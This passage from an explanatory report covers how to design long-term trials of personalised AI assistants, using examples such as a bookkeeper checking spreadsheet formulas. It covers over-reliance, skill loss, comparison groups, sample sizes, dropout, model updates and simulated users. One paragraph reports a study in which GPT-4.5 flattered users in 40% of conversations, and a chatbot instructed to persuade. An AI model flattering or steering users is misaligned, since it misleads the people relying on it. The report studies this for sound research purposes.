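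Feedback made people more cautious with the bad adviser but seems to have made them less cautious with the good one, since 67% is well above 38%. This is a problem for everyday assistants, which are usually right. After seeing several answers confirmed, a user has good reason to trust the assistant in general but still has no way to recognise its next wrong answer.

These experiments involved only five conversations in one session, with a chatbot instructed to persuade, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. But they do suggest that a trial that corrects every answer would overstate how well people adjust in daily life, so researchers should give participants only as much feedback as real users get. They can measure over-reliance separately, on practice tasks set in an invented company with its own rules, where mistakes can go uncorrected until the end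 of the trial without affecting anyone's real work.

### Skill without the assistant

The largest of the repeated-use studies measured how people performed without AI help. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) analysed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against chess programs on the website Lichess. After a game, players could ask an AI to show them their mistakes and the best moves. The researchers checked whether players who asked for this feedback more often made better moves in later games.

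Riedl and Bogert found no link between feedback on wins or losses and later move accuracy once they adjusted for differences in who asked for feedback and when. Before that adjustment, each loss that a player had analysed was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, and each analysed win with a fall of 0.05. Players analysed 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the feedback.

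The adjustment is less convincing than a randomised experiment would be. It relies partly on whether a player had used the feature before, which Riedl and Bogert take to reflect whether the player knew about it. But more motivated players may also discover the feature sooner. The study is therefore good evidence that simply comparing users with non-users is misleading, but weaker evidence that the feedback had no effect.

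Ibrahim and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which people who had written with a language model continued to produce less varied ideas after they lost access to it. But according to de Jong, studies that follow people over time mostly examine whether they rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently. He also warns that help designed to protect this ability could replace it. If the bookkeeper checks a formula only when the assistant asks "Are you sure?", she may stop checking when the question no longer appears.

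A final test should therefore remove the assistant's warnings and prompts as well as its answers. It should also test two skills separately, for example by having the bookkeeper write some formulas herself and then look for errors in formulas that someone else wrote. Losing some skill at writing formulas may be acceptable if she will always have an assistant, but she still needs to be able to catch its mistakes.

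The tests before and after the trial need different sets of tasks of equal difficulty. If half the participants get one set first and half get the other, any remaining difference in difficulty will not look like learning. Some people should do the same work without an assistant during the trial, because skills change with practice anyway. Another test a few weeks later would show whether any loss of skill lasts, or whether people just needed time to get used to working alone again.

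### Comparisons that isolate personalisation

The self-selection in the chess study would also be a problem if a company compared users who had turned memory on with those who had turned it off, because the two groups probably differ in their work and their attitudes to AI. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning users to a version with or without memory.

Random assignment is not enough if the personalised version also gives more help, or better help, than the version it competes with. Three comparison groups can separate these effects. Suppose the personalised assistant decides when to warn the bookkeeper from her past mistakes and its own confidence in each formula:

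| Comparison group | What the bookkeeper gets | What it means if personalised help does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed help | The best single rule, the same for everyone | Personalisation is an improvement on a good standard product |
| Random help | The same number of warnings, at random moments | It matters when the warnings appear |
| Help fitted to someone else | Warnings chosen from another user's past mistakes and the assistant's confidence in her own formulas | It matters that the warnings fit this particular person |

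The last comparison is the most precise because it removes only the match between the person and the help, as the swapped policy did in the alien clinic. The fixed rule should be developed as carefully as the personalised one, since almost any rule can outperform a bad baseline.

Long-term memory needs different comparisons, such as full memory, memory limited to facts about the bookkeeper's work, and no memory. Giving the assistant another customer's memories would violate that customer's privacy, and the bookkeeper would soon notice if it asked about a greyhound she does not own. If an assistant has both memory and an adaptation policy, researchers need four groups (both, memory only, policy only, and neither) to tell which one caused a change.

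It also helps to check that participants received the intended treatment. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's replies felt personalised or generic. If the personalised group notices no difference, a finding of no effect may mean only that the personalisation was too slight. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers checked daily for three weeks that participants were doing their assigned activity, and included a control group that did not use a chatbot.

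A study needs fewer participants if each person tries every version of the assistant, but habits from one version could carry over to the next, so separate groups are safer for studying reliance.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers expect over-reliance of 30% with fixed help and 20% with personalised help. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. If every judgment comes from a different person, the number of judgments needed in each group is:

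*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

It would be wasteful to recruit 290 people for one judgment each. But ten judgments from one person provide less information than ten from different people, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. If *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them, the total must increase by this factor:

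1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Each group then needs about 812 judgments, or 82 people.

Giving each person more wrong answers soon does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 20 wrong answers each, a group still needs 70 people, and no number of wrong answers would reduce this below 58. Wrong answers also take time to collect in ordinary work.

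If a quarter of the participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 110 people per group, or 440 across personalised help and the three comparison groups. If good fixed help already reduces over-reliance to 25%, detecting a further fall to 20% takes about 306 people per group before allowing for dropout. Testing whether personalisation helps beginners by 10 percentage points more than it helps experts takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall difference of 10 points.

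### How long it should last

A trial has to be long enough for the assistant to build up a history and for the user to form habits. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of companion apps to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. In the third week, their impressions of it began to resemble their impressions of their own AI companions, a change that a two-week study would have missed.

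Four weeks may be enough for first impressions of a chatbot, but probably not for skills or for work that follows a monthly cycle. For bookkeepers, a reasonable trial might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Everyone takes the unaided test and a reliance test with the same standard assistant, and researchers then assign the groups at random |
| Weeks 1 to 12 | People do their ordinary work with their assigned assistant, while researchers record time, settings and model versions |
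| Weeks 4, 8 and 12 | Practice tasks with ten wrong answers and at least as many right ones, followed by questions about awareness |
| Week 13 | Test without the assistant |
| Week 17 | Second test without the assistant, after which researchers explain the planted mistakes |

The reliance test at the start shows who over-relied before the trial. Researchers can also adjust for these existing differences, which can reduce the number of people they need.

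### Dropout and model updates

People who leave a trial can make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose a group of 100 has 50 careful people, who follow 10% of wrong advice, and 50 less careful people, who follow 50%. Average over-reliance is 30%. If 30 of the less careful people get tired of the warnings and leave, the average among the remaining 70 is about 21%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. This drop of about 9 percentage points is nearly as large as the improvement in the sample-size example.

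In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth. If people who never came to like the chatbot were more likely to leave, that could explain part of the change in impressions. Researchers should report how many people left each group and what their earlier results were, and should invite those who left to the final tests. They should still count people who stopped using the assistant in their assigned group, because causing people to stop can be one of a product's effects.

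The model should stay the same throughout a study, but the company that provides it may withdraw it. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and switched to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had retired the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also gave up the position it had to defend in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never gave up its position. The fourth experiment also recruited from the general public instead of from students, so differences from the earlier results could have several causes.

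Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy. If an update is unavoidable, every group should get it on the same day so that the groups remain comparable, though changes over time within a group become hard to interpret. Updates can also affect people's attitudes. The logistics experts came to trust their planning system over the years despite its flaws, but frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust and made the system harder to understand.

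Researchers can also learn from updates if they have something to compare them with. Riedl and Bogert looked at 42 updates to Lichess, 24 of which affected the analysis feature. In the 15 days after those updates, the variety of opening moves on the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas after the other 18 it rose by 0.19. Without the unrelated updates, the researchers could not have ruled out that people play differently after any change to the site. A company could likewise compare updates that changed its assistant's memory with updates that did not.

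### Which studies tested personalisation

Most of the research on repeated use does not compare personalised help with any other kind:

| Study | Design | Length | Compared personalised help with other help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Four experiments, 1,057 people | One session of five conversations | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Three surveys of 21 to 36 people | Six months | No |
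| Hwang and colleagues | Weekly chats, 110 people at the start | Four weeks | No, everyone's chatbot had memory |
| *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* | Interviews with logistics experts | Several years of use | No |
| Riedl and Bogert | Records of 52,251 chess players | Up to 50 games each | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Randomised trial, 992 people | Five days | Yes |

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also compared personalised with non-personalised AI over four weeks. It measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Their answers don't show whether the advice they followed was good.

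The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to what is needed, because they counted how many good and bad suggestions people accepted. However, the trial lasted five days, which is a short time for habits to form, and the task was unrelated to the earlier conversations.

### Simulated users

A trial with hundreds of people over four months is expensive, so developers often have language models play the users instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. They also often rated the assistant more favourably.

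Simulated users can make an assistant look better or worse than it is, so developers cannot correct for their errors with a simple adjustment. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that testing with simulated users underestimated an assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap grew with age. A company that tested only with simulators could miss a problem that affects one group of its customers.

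Simulation is particularly ill-suited to evaluating personalisation, because the benefit of personalisation depends on how much people differ. In the comparison with 451 people, the simulators behaved more uniformly than the people. If every simulated bookkeeper checks formulas similarly, one fixed setting will suit them all, and personalisation will look less useful than it is. A simulator also cannot show whether a person loses a skill over four months.

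Simulation is more useful for testing the assistant itself. Developers could simulate a year of conversations with a thousand invented bookkeepers to check whether a deleted note comes back, or whether a policy that has hidden the warnings ever shows them again. The results depend mainly on the software, and a failure is worth fixing even if the simulated users are unrealistic. These simulations could also help developers choose two or three versions to test on people.

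Researchers have to compare simulators with people before using them as evidence about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as checking whether simulated participants reproduce the size of effects from earlier experiments, or comparing the spread of responses. The spread matters more for personalisation because a simulator can match the average response without reproducing the differences between careful and credulous users. A good match on single decisions would not show that simulated users change over months as real ones do, so researchers would need a long trial with people to check that.
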